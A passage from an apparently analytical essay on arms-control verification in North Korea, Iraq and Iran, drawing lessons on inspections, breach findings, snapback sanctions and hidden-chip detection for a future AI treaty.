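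The suspicion that North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb, proved better founded. In October 2002 an American delegation confronted North Korean officials about the equipment. In November the consortium supplying the oil announced that it would stop, and in December North Korea restarted work at Yongbyon and cut the IAEA's seals. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. By the end of June it had separated the plutonium from the stored fuel, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear bomb.

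### Eight years without an answer

38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) concludes that North Korea complied with the freeze on plutonium production. Albright's 1994 projections give a rough idea of how much the freeze achieved.

| Plutonium | Amount | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly hidden before inspections began | 6–13 kg | 1–2 bombs |
| In the fuel removed in 1994 | 25 kg | 5 bombs |
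| Small reactor's output, 1995–2002, without a freeze | 40 kg | 8 bombs |
| Middle-sized reactor's output, if it had opened in 1997 | 200 kg | 40 bombs |

The last row is speculative, because North Korea might not have finished that reactor on time. Even excluding that row, the freeze denied North Korea material for about 13 bombs for eight years, while the unanswered question concerned material for one or two. On these figures, the United States was right to accept the freeze in 1994 without first establishing what was in the waste sites.

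Knowing how much plutonium North Korea had separated might not have changed the decision either, because a freeze was attractive whether the amount was grams or kilograms. If inspectors had found evidence of missing kilograms, China might have accepted sanctions, but the United States would still not have known where the plutonium was. If they had found evidence of only a few grams, the spent fuel in the pond would still have been dangerous.

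But leaving the question open weakened the agreement. Froscher notes that the delay seemed to permit a continuing violation, one of several complaints that eroded support for the deal in Washington, where Congress was already reluctant to pay for the oil. The uncertainty lasted as long as the freeze. In November 2002 a CIA fact sheet, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, still credited North Korea with one or possibly two weapons made from plutonium produced before 1992. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that it had none in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, and enough for about 45 in 2020. The dispute over the older plutonium hardly mattered after North Korea separated the stored fuel.

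The halt in oil deliveries also shows how a penalty for one breach can release a state from a more important restraint. The enrichment programme seriously violated North Korea's promises, but in 2002 it was still at an early stage, while the stored fuel could have been made into bomb material within months. The United States could have tried to keep the fuel frozen while it negotiated over enrichment, but it had just caught North Korea cheating and would have found that approach difficult to defend at home.

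An AI treaty that relied on a similar pause could set a fixed date for a full account of past activity, so that construction delays could not postpone it indefinitely. It could also require the dangerous material to be moved out of the state's reach. North Korea needed only about six months to turn its stored fuel into separated plutonium, because the fuel had never left Yongbyon. If State A switched off its chips but kept them in the warehouses, it could restart them in much less than six months.

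## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: inspections overtaken by war

Inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere they asked, whereas those in North Korea ten years earlier never got into the two sites they most wanted to see. Over sixteen weeks they found some banned missiles in Iraq but no sign that it was still making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American-led search teams did not find the weapons either.

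### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would continue until it did. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons that year, with no inspectors present. In 1995 UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having, and Iraq admitted that it had hidden long-range missiles, which it said it had since destroyed. The inspectors could not verify this and demanded more intrusive access. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the Council's inspectors stayed away for almost four years.

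The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, examined why a government without banned stockpiles had behaved like this. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* reported that Saddam Hussein wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted to keep the knowledge needed to rebuild his weapons later, with as little foreign intrusion and loss of face as possible. His main worry was Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred the Americans from going further in 1991. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the search, concluded that Saddam had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had the weapons, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002.

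This is close to Baliga and Sjöström's game, in which an unarmed state refuses inspection because proof of weakness could invite an attack. But much of the obstruction in the late 1990s may have had another motive, which was to protect Saddam himself. Inspectors were by then investigating how Iraq hid things, and this led them to the security services that guarded him. Rules on access can ease a ruler's fears for his safety, but they can't help a state that is bluffing, because any inspection that proves it is unarmed also ends the bluff.

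The evidence about Iraq's motives is weaker than the evidence about its weapons, because the Iraq Survey Group found no written plan and relied heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution. Iraq had broken the limit on missiles and had obstructed inspectors for years. But the most important charge, that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, was a false positive.

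### Resolution 1441

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach, gave it a "final opportunity to comply" and ordered inspections. On a response ladder, inspections usually come before a finding of breach. Like the IAEA's finding against North Korea, this one rested largely on the failure to cooperate with inspectors, an offence that was easy to prove.

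The resolution gave inspectors immediate access to any site, including presidential palaces, and let them stop all movement around a site before a search (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). They could interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. If it lied or failed to cooperate, the inspectors would report this and the Council would meet to consider what to do. The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

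All fifteen members voted for the resolution, but they disagreed about who would make the final decision. France welcomed the removal of any "automaticity" in the use of force. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report a violation. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that the resolution contained no hidden trigger. But he added that if the Council failed to act decisively after a further violation, the resolution would not stop a state from defending itself or enforcing the Council's earlier resolutions.

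### What the inspectors found

Inspections began on 27 November. UNMOVIC, a new UN commission led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, now led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. By the time they left in March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA reported in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that it got into every place it asked to see "without conditions or delay".

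UNMOVIC had more difficulty getting access to people than to buildings. It requested 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and got 14. Even those were of uncertain value, because a scientist who contradicted the government might be punished later.

The most important find was the Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq had declared it and argued that its range was legal, but a panel of international experts calculated that it was not. Iraq gave in, and from 1 March it destroyed 72 of the missiles while inspectors watched. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council on 7 March in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003). Inspectors also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty warheads that could have carried chemicals, and a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas.

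The inspectors also followed up specific allegations. American analysts thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. ElBaradei told the Council on the same day that the tubes were most probably for rockets, as Iraq had said. Documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. After three months, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

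American intelligence agencies had reached a very different conclusion five months earlier, in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The table compares their estimate with what inspectors found and with the results of the search after the invasion. A US presidential commission's *Case Study* of Iraq summarised the results of that search.

| Subject | US estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Search after the invasion |
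|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted, with a bomb probable by 2007 to 2009 | No evidence of a revival | Not restarted after 1991 |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes in stock | No significant quantities | No substantial stocks |
| Mobile biological weapons plants | In existence | None found | No evidence |
| Missiles | Ranges beyond the legal limit | Confirmed | Confirmed |

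The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgement. They acknowledged in the same document that they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. They thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets and called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious".

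### How far confidence should have fallen

How much a clean search should lower confidence that there is a violation depends on how likely the search was to find one and how confident people were at the start. In the table below, the detection rates and starting confidence levels are invented, and inspectors never mistake an innocent site for a guilty one.

| Chance of finding weapons if they exist | Confidence after a clean search, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
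|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 41% |
| 60% | 78% | 29% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |

Someone who was initially 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and who thought inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding them, could reasonably still be 78 percent sure after the clean results up to March 2003. Those results alone therefore did not prove that Iraq had disarmed, and Blix never claimed they did.

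But the inspectors also discredited some of the evidence that had made people so sure. If the tubes were for rockets and the Niger documents were forgeries, analysts had to recalculate the nuclear estimate from a lower starting point, as in the right-hand column. A nuclear programme also needs large, distinctive facilities, so inspectors were more likely to find one than a few drums of anthrax. By March, confidence in the nuclear charge should have collapsed, and confidence in the chemical and biological charges should have fallen by less.

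### Why it stayed high

In 1991 American agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they were determined not to be fooled again. According to *Case Study*, their initially reasonable suspicion hardened until they required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some analysts treated contrary information as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a "cover story", although the tubes matched rockets that Iraq had shown inspectors in 1996.

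If finding weapons would make an analyst more confident that they exist, finding none must make the analyst at least slightly less confident. The change may fairly be small, because good concealment can also explain why inspectors find nothing. But analysts who become more suspicious whatever the inspectors report are no longer using inspections as a test. One safeguard is for governments to write down, before inspectors go in, which results would make them less suspicious and by how much.

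The agencies also counted some evidence more than once. Almost all their information about the mobile biological plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that frequent reports to the president on the same subject could seem to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. There were doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN, but nobody told Powell about them.

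The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. That finding does not explain why their political leaders did not ask for new judgements. According to the Acronym Institute, Lord Butler's official inquiry in Britain was "surprised" that nobody in government had reassessed the intelligence when inspectors failed to find anything.

Iraq's legal position added to the confusion. The Council had required Iraq to account for its old weapons, which was fair after so many lies, but Iraq had destroyed many of them without witnesses and could not produce convincing records. In early 2003 it dug up the remains of bombs built to carry biological agents, at a site where it claimed to have destroyed 157 of them in 1991. Including those found in earlier excavations, 128 bombs were accounted for. This supported Iraq's story but could not show how much biological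 agent it had originally made.

The burden of proof determines who loses if doubt remains, but it doesn't indicate how likely the accusation is to be true. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) records that Blix warned the Council in June against assuming that weapons existed just because Iraq had not accounted for them. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to be present whenever a state scraps forbidden chips or deletes a forbidden model.

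### The argument that only force had won access

Supporters of the war had a good reply to calls for more inspections. Iraq had kept the Council's inspectors out for years while sanctions weakened. It agreed to readmit them in September 2002, when Washington was pressing the Council to authorise force. Blix thought the prompt access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure", and ElBaradei said much the same about Iraq's greater cooperation in February and March. Iraq did not seriously try to account for its old weapons until the end of January, as an invasion looked increasingly likely.

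The threat of invasion could not last forever. An army waiting near a border is expensive, its soldiers need relief, and the countries that host it may lose patience. But the Council's resolutions called for permanent monitoring, even after disarmament. If the troops had gone home, Saddam might have shut the inspectors out again, and the Iraq Survey Group's findings about his ambitions suggest he would have wanted to.

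This argument shows that access depended on a threat, but not that the threat had to be carried out in March. On 7 March Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. ElBaradei hoped to give the Council a thorough nuclear assessment soon. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March. On 19 March the war began, and Blix presented UNMOVIC's programme for the remaining work to the Council.

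A few more months of inspections would probably have settled the nuclear question. They might not have settled the other questions, since Blix reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of missing items. At some point the Council would have had to accept permanent monitoring in place of a full account of the past, much as the United States did with North Korea in 1994. That would have left some risk, but cameras and surprise visits would have made it harder for Saddam to rebuild anything.

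A threat also works best if the threatened government can remove it by cooperating. Iraq opened its sites, destroyed its best missiles while an invasion force gathered nearby, and was invaded anyway. Any other government under suspicion could conclude that admitting inspectors would weaken its defences without making it safer.

### Whose threshold counted

In the earlier example of a military strike on a suspected data centre, the threshold for attacking was a 9 percent chance of a breach if inspection was impossible, and 31 percent if inspectors could detect 80 percent of breaches. A government that weighed the harms the same way in Iraq and was 17 percent sure of a breach in March 2003 should have kept inspecting if it expected access to continue, and invaded if it expected access to end. Two governments that agreed on the evidence could therefore disagree about the war if only one of them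 expected access to continue.

The United States also applied a different test from the one the inspectors used. Negroponte had told the Council in November that any Iraqi failure to comply would show that Iraq had no intention of disarming. Iraq could fail this test even if inspectors found nothing for months, for example by handing over documents too slowly. Blix himself told the Council that Iraq's recent efforts, three or four months after the resolution, were not the "immediate" cooperation the resolution had demanded.

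France, Russia, China and Germany wanted the inspections to continue, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Cooperating with Disarmament Procedures, but Many Banned Weapons Remain Unaccounted For* (2003). Under Resolution 1441, the next step was for the Council to consider the inspectors' reports, but the United States and Britain had the means to act without its agreement. A treaty body can set a 90 percent standard for its own sanctions, but that standard does not bind a state that can act alone. The draft superintelligence treaty would even permit such a state to do so.

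Treaty designers can still make inspections more useful to the states most likely to use force. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for intelligence that it could check on the ground, but received only limited help, most of it near the end. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. If governments had to hand over their best leads at the start, inspectors could test them before an army was in place, and the governments would find it harder to ignore the results. Once a government has sent its troops, each week of waiting is a burden, but inspectors may need those weeks to show that the government is wrong.

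## Iran, 2002 to 2026: two decades of graded pressure and an automatic return of sanctions

In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, ElBaradei visited a half-built uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in neighbouring Iran. An Iranian opposition group and Western intelligence services had exposed the plant the previous August, according to the Associated Press' *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. Such plants use centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a concentration of up to 5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran said it wanted only reactor fuel.

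Over the 22 years after 2002, other governments responded to Iran's nuclear program with questions, inspections, sanctions and a deal. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Why the first referral took so long

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly illegal, because the rules Iran then followed normally required a state to declare a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003, inspectors found clearer breaches. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without declaring it, and had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. ElBaradei reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden some of this work for 18 years, but he had so far found no evidence linking it to a weapons programme.

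The IAEA's Board did not find Iran in breach until 24 September 2005, and it based the finding on breaches described in the November 2003 report. The Board therefore had the evidence it needed for 22 months and chose to wait. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December.

The Board delayed a referral because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had already won concessions. Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003, and from that December it also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. A referral would have put both concessions at risk, and the Europeans could no longer have used the threat of one in negotiations. The Board acted after Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005, so its response depended more on Iran's defiance than on the strength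 of the evidence.

The early pressure probably achieved a great deal. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a secret weapons programme in autumn 2003, mainly because the exposure of its nuclear work had brought international scrutiny. The later pressure had mixed results. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, the month of the referral, and announced that it would restart enrichment. The Security Council had imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010, and Russia and China voted for all of them. Over roughly the same years, Iran increased its centrifuges from 164 to about 19,000. Sanctions damaged its economy and gave it a reason to bargain, but the United States also had to accept that Iran would keep some enrichment.

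### Twenty-four days to open a suspect site

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol.

The deal included a procedure for suspected secret sites. The IAEA would first explain its concerns and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, which started a clock:

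- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on some other way to settle the concern.
- If they failed, a Joint Commission had 7 days to decide what Iran must do.
- Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The commission had eight members: Iran, the six other countries and the European Union. Five votes were enough for a decision. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could therefore order an inspection even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

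Critics complained that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. That is long enough to empty a building, but traces of uranium are hard to remove. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. By the time inspectors took samples in February 2019, somebody had removed the containers stored there and scraped the ground, but the samples still contained uranium particles. A forbidden training run might leave no such traces. In 24 days, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do about twice the computing that the draft superintelligence treaty allows, and its operators could then delete the records.

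Nobody appears to have used the procedure. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had only four votes, one too few to order an inspection without Russia or China. When Iran refused access to two other sites in early 2020, inspectors waited about seven months to get in.

### How snapback reversed the veto

Any member of the deal that thought another had broken it could start a dispute process with fixed deadlines.

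| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Joint Commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-person advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Security Council votes on whether to keep UN sanctions lifted | 30 days |

Unless the members agreed to extend a stage, the whole process took 65 days. The last stage became known as "snapback". Normally a permanent member can veto sanctions on an ally. Under snapback, all the old UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. This meant that a Russian veto could no longer protect Iran, and that an American, British or French veto could bring the sanctions back.

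Russia and China agreed to give up their veto over the return of sanctions in 2015, when there was no particular accusation to argue about. That is probably the best time to ask powerful states for such a concession. Negotiators of an AI treaty might find it easier to get the United States and China to accept a similar rule at the start than to get their votes against an ally later.

The standards of evidence were vague. Under Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, the IAEA's chief had to report to the Council any "reasonable grounds" for concern (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). But a government in the deal could trigger snapback, a far more severe step, if it believed that another member's "non-performance" was significant, even without a breach finding from the IAEA or anyone else.

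### Small breaches and one large penalty

Governments had good reason not to trigger snapback lightly, because Iran had said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. This discouraged false accusations, but it also made governments less likely to use snapback against small breaches.

Snapback could only restore the UN sanctions in full, which made it a poor response to small breaches. Suppose that losing the deal would do the Europeans 60 units of harm. They would then trigger snapback only if it prevented more than 60 units of harm, so they would ignore a breach that did 10. If they could instead restore a tenth of the sanctions, with only 6 units of harm to themselves, and this was enough to make Iran reverse the breach, they would do better to respond. The deal did let governments withdraw some of their own concessions, and in October 2023 the Europeans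 kept sanctions of their own that were due to lapse.

Iran's breaches after 2018 show the problem, although Iran did not start the deal's collapse. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in steps a year later. The Europeans opened the dispute process in January 2020 but did not take it to the Security Council. The United States tried to trigger snapback that August, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

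In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is technically close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had added an average of one bomb's worth every five months, so no single month was an obvious time to impose a penalty that could destroy what remained of the deal.

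### The finding of 12 June 2025

A separate dispute concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran denies having sought nuclear weapons. The IAEA's Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 that called on Iran to cooperate fully, according to a list the agency published.

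On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, Reuters reported. The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. It added, as it had about North Korea in 1993, that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The resolution also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", according to a brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

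The breach finding therefore dealt mainly with old activities, while the greatest danger came from newer uranium that Iran had declared. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency had also said in May 2025 that it had no credible indications of a similar ongoing secret programme. Governments could reasonably fear that Iran might decide to build a bomb quickly, but no inspection could confirm a prediction about its intentions.

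On the day of the finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but on 13 June Israel began bombing Iran. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

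Israel had been planning the attack for months, so the finding probably did not cause it. But the attack came before the finding could have any effect, and two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

### What the strikes did to the evidence

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, severely reducing Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. They also ended the inspections that showed where the existing uranium was. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

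Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that Iran has moved uranium to a secret site, and that a visit to the storage tunnels would reveal such a move 95 percent of the time. A visit that found nothing missing would lower the chance to about 1 percent. Without a visit, the chance stays at 20 percent or rises. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. By late November 2026, inspectors had not seen Iran's stock for more than 17 months.

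A strike on State A's warehouses could similarly destroy the chips and prevent further training, but leave copies of a finished model in places nobody was monitoring.

### Sanctions return before the deadline

The Europeans' right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They triggered it on 28 August and offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran could have met these conditions whether or not it had broken the rules, although the bombing had given it security reasons to refuse.

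On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September only four members of the Security Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 30 days after the European request, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

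The expiry date made it harder for the Europeans to wait a few months and see whether the Cairo agreement led to inspections. If they waited past mid-October without an agreed extension, they would lose the only severe penalty that Russia could not veto. The designers of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by having any such deadline extend automatically while an inquiry is open.

Snapback's voting rule restored the UN resolutions, but it could not make governments enforce them. The resolutions reimpose financial and nuclear restrictions and require Iran to suspend all enrichment, as the EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board. Iran calls the measures "null and void", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), and Russia and China also reject them. Inspectors cannot check whether Iran has stopped enriching.

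### Inspections and war in 2026

Iran did allow some inspections after the June 2025 strikes. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities. By mid-February 2026 they had visited none of the bombed facilities but all of the undamaged ones, except a power plant in early construction. That month satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for access there. For the new enrichment plant, it offered to start by examining the design in Tehran, a mild first step that would not have required Iran to let inspectors into the site.

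Grossi, the IAEA's current head, attended talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1 June for three days.

In June American officials described an initial agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026) reported Vice-President J.D. Vance's announcement that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. But Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any plan to admit them, and Grossi then said the deal did grant access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear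 inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Inspectors did not get into any declared nuclear facility between June and September, as the four Western powers complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the breach it had found fifteen months earlier. Russia and China, which had voted to report Iran in 2006, voted against. They can also veto any new measures, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The referral added little pressure because the old UN sanctions had returned a year before.

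The resolution's sponsors argued that the Board had repeatedly postponed the report to give Iran time, and that this patience had not improved Iran's cooperation (the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). This is true, but the fifteen months were a poor test of patience because Israel and the United States bombed Iran twice during that time and the old sanctions returned.

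Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that by mid-November the US and Iran were negotiating quietly to avoid another major round of fighting. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The IAEA was urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards wider access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

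### How much Iran's refusal reveals

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical reason why inspectors cannot return, and that Iran is still legally required to admit them.

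Iran may be breaking its obligations by refusing inspections, but the refusal is weak evidence that it is building a bomb. Inspectors' reports would reveal which equipment had survived and where the uranium was, and Iran's enemies could use that information to choose their next targets. A government with no bomb programme would worry about this too. Iran has mainly admitted inspectors to places nobody bombed, which fits both an attempt to hide a weapons programme and an attempt to protect what is left of a civilian one.

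Inspectors could offer to move the uranium to a guarded site, or to a third country, as soon as they had measured it. Iran would then have less reason to fear that an inspection would guide an attack, so a refusal would reveal more about its intentions. But Iran would also lose its strongest bargaining chip, so it would probably want something substantial in return.

### Less access after each step

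The table shows what followed the main steps against Iran from 2020.

| Step | What followed |
|---|---|
| Board resolution, June 2020 | Access to two disputed sites within about three months |
| Board resolution, June 2022 | Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras |
| Board resolution, November 2022 | Iran began 60 percent enrichment at a second plant |
| Board resolution, November 2024 | Iran announced that it would run more advanced centrifuges |
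| Breach finding, June 2025 | Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan |
| Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | Iran said it would suspend the Cairo inspection agreement |
| Board resolution, November 2025 | Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement |

Iran might have taken some of these steps anyway. The Cairo agreement was failing before Iran formally ended it, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to implement it. But the pattern suggests that even a mild resolution can leave inspectors with less information if the accused state responds by reducing access. A treaty body deciding whether to escalate should take that possible loss into account.

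Iran could easily retaliate in this way because much of the access was optional. It had never ratified the Additional Protocol, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. The first period began when the Europeans offered talks instead of a referral, and the second when sanctions were lifted. Pressure helped bring Iran to both bargains, but Iran gave inspectors the most access while it was getting, or expecting, something in return.

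### Weighing two decades

Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon in the 24 years since the exposure of Natanz, whereas North Korea tested one 13 years after first announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. Graded pressure is part of the reason. It probably helped to stop Iran's weapons programme in 2003, and the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's uranium stock below one bomb's worth from 2016 until after the United States left the deal.

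The governments that pressed Iran gained years in which it had no bomb. But Iran used that time to learn how to build and run thousands of centrifuges, knowledge that bombing cannot remove, and it shortened the time it would need to make a bomb.

Because the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal, no one can know whether it would have lasted. The deal's critics say that some of the main limits on centrifuges were due to expire in January 2026 and most limits on enrichment in 2031, so Iran could have waited and then expanded its programme legally. Its defenders reply that Iran was complying with the limits when the United States reimposed sanctions, and that there would have been time to negotiate a successor before the limits expired. The critics may be right about what Iran would have done in 2031, but the withdrawal gave Iran a reason to exceed the limits in 2019.

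## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all four arms-control disputes, inspectors or investigators collected evidence before governments settled on their strongest response. The disputes still ended very differently.

| | Syria (2014–2021) | North Korea (1992–1994) | Iraq (2002–2003) | Iran (2002–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Reports of new chemical attacks in 2014 | Samples that contradicted its declaration in July 1992 | Hidden programmes found after the 1991 war | Exposure of Natanz in August 2002 |
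| Early steps | Fact-finding, then teams to identify the attackers | Questions, samples, a request for a special inspection | 968 inspections in sixteen weeks | Inspections and talks, with enrichment suspended |
| Time to a finding | 3 years for the Ltamenah attacks | 9 months | None, because the finding came before the inspections | 3 years for the first finding |
| Did the evidence improve? | Yes, slowly | Yes, until North Korea refused access | Yes, and it pointed towards innocence on the main charge | Yes at first, but it grew much worse after 2021 |
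| Strongest response | Loss of its vote, plus air strikes outside the treaty | Threats of sanctions and strikes, then a deal | Invasion | UN sanctions and two bombing campaigns |
| Error | False negative: hidden weapons remained until the government fell | Partly avoided: the freeze held for eight years, but a bomb test followed in 2006 | False positive on the main charge | Unsettled: no bomb test, but nobody can verify the uranium |

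The last row depends on which charge one counts. Iraq did have illegal missiles, for example, so that accusation was correct.

### Whether the early steps produced new evidence

As the earlier model showed, a middle step reduces both kinds of error only if its result could change what governments do. Inspectors in Iraq produced such a result when they discredited the nuclear charge, and investigators in Syria did when they matched sarin to Syria's own stockpile. In North Korea, the evidence stopped improving once the government closed off the two waste sites. In Iran, inspectors learned most while a deal gave them access, and they have learned little since June 2025.

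Much of the evidence in these cases survived because it was physical, like the uranium particles at Turquzabad. The operator of a forbidden training run can delete the logs and keep the model, so inspectors would have to find the chips or people willing to talk about them.

Finding hidden chips may become the weakest part of an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as violations come to require less computing power. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

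Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about 12 megawatts after five years, close to the size at which satellite searches begin to miss data centres. A state could also spread its training over many smaller clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies as a problem for inspectors.

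Some hidden data centers would be easier to detect during construction than afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100s under the sea, but the expense would make sense only if concealment was the main aim. The best chance of catching such a project would be to watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. An AI treaty body would therefore need to gather much of its evidence before a suspicious site was operating.

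### Whether the early steps were politically cheap

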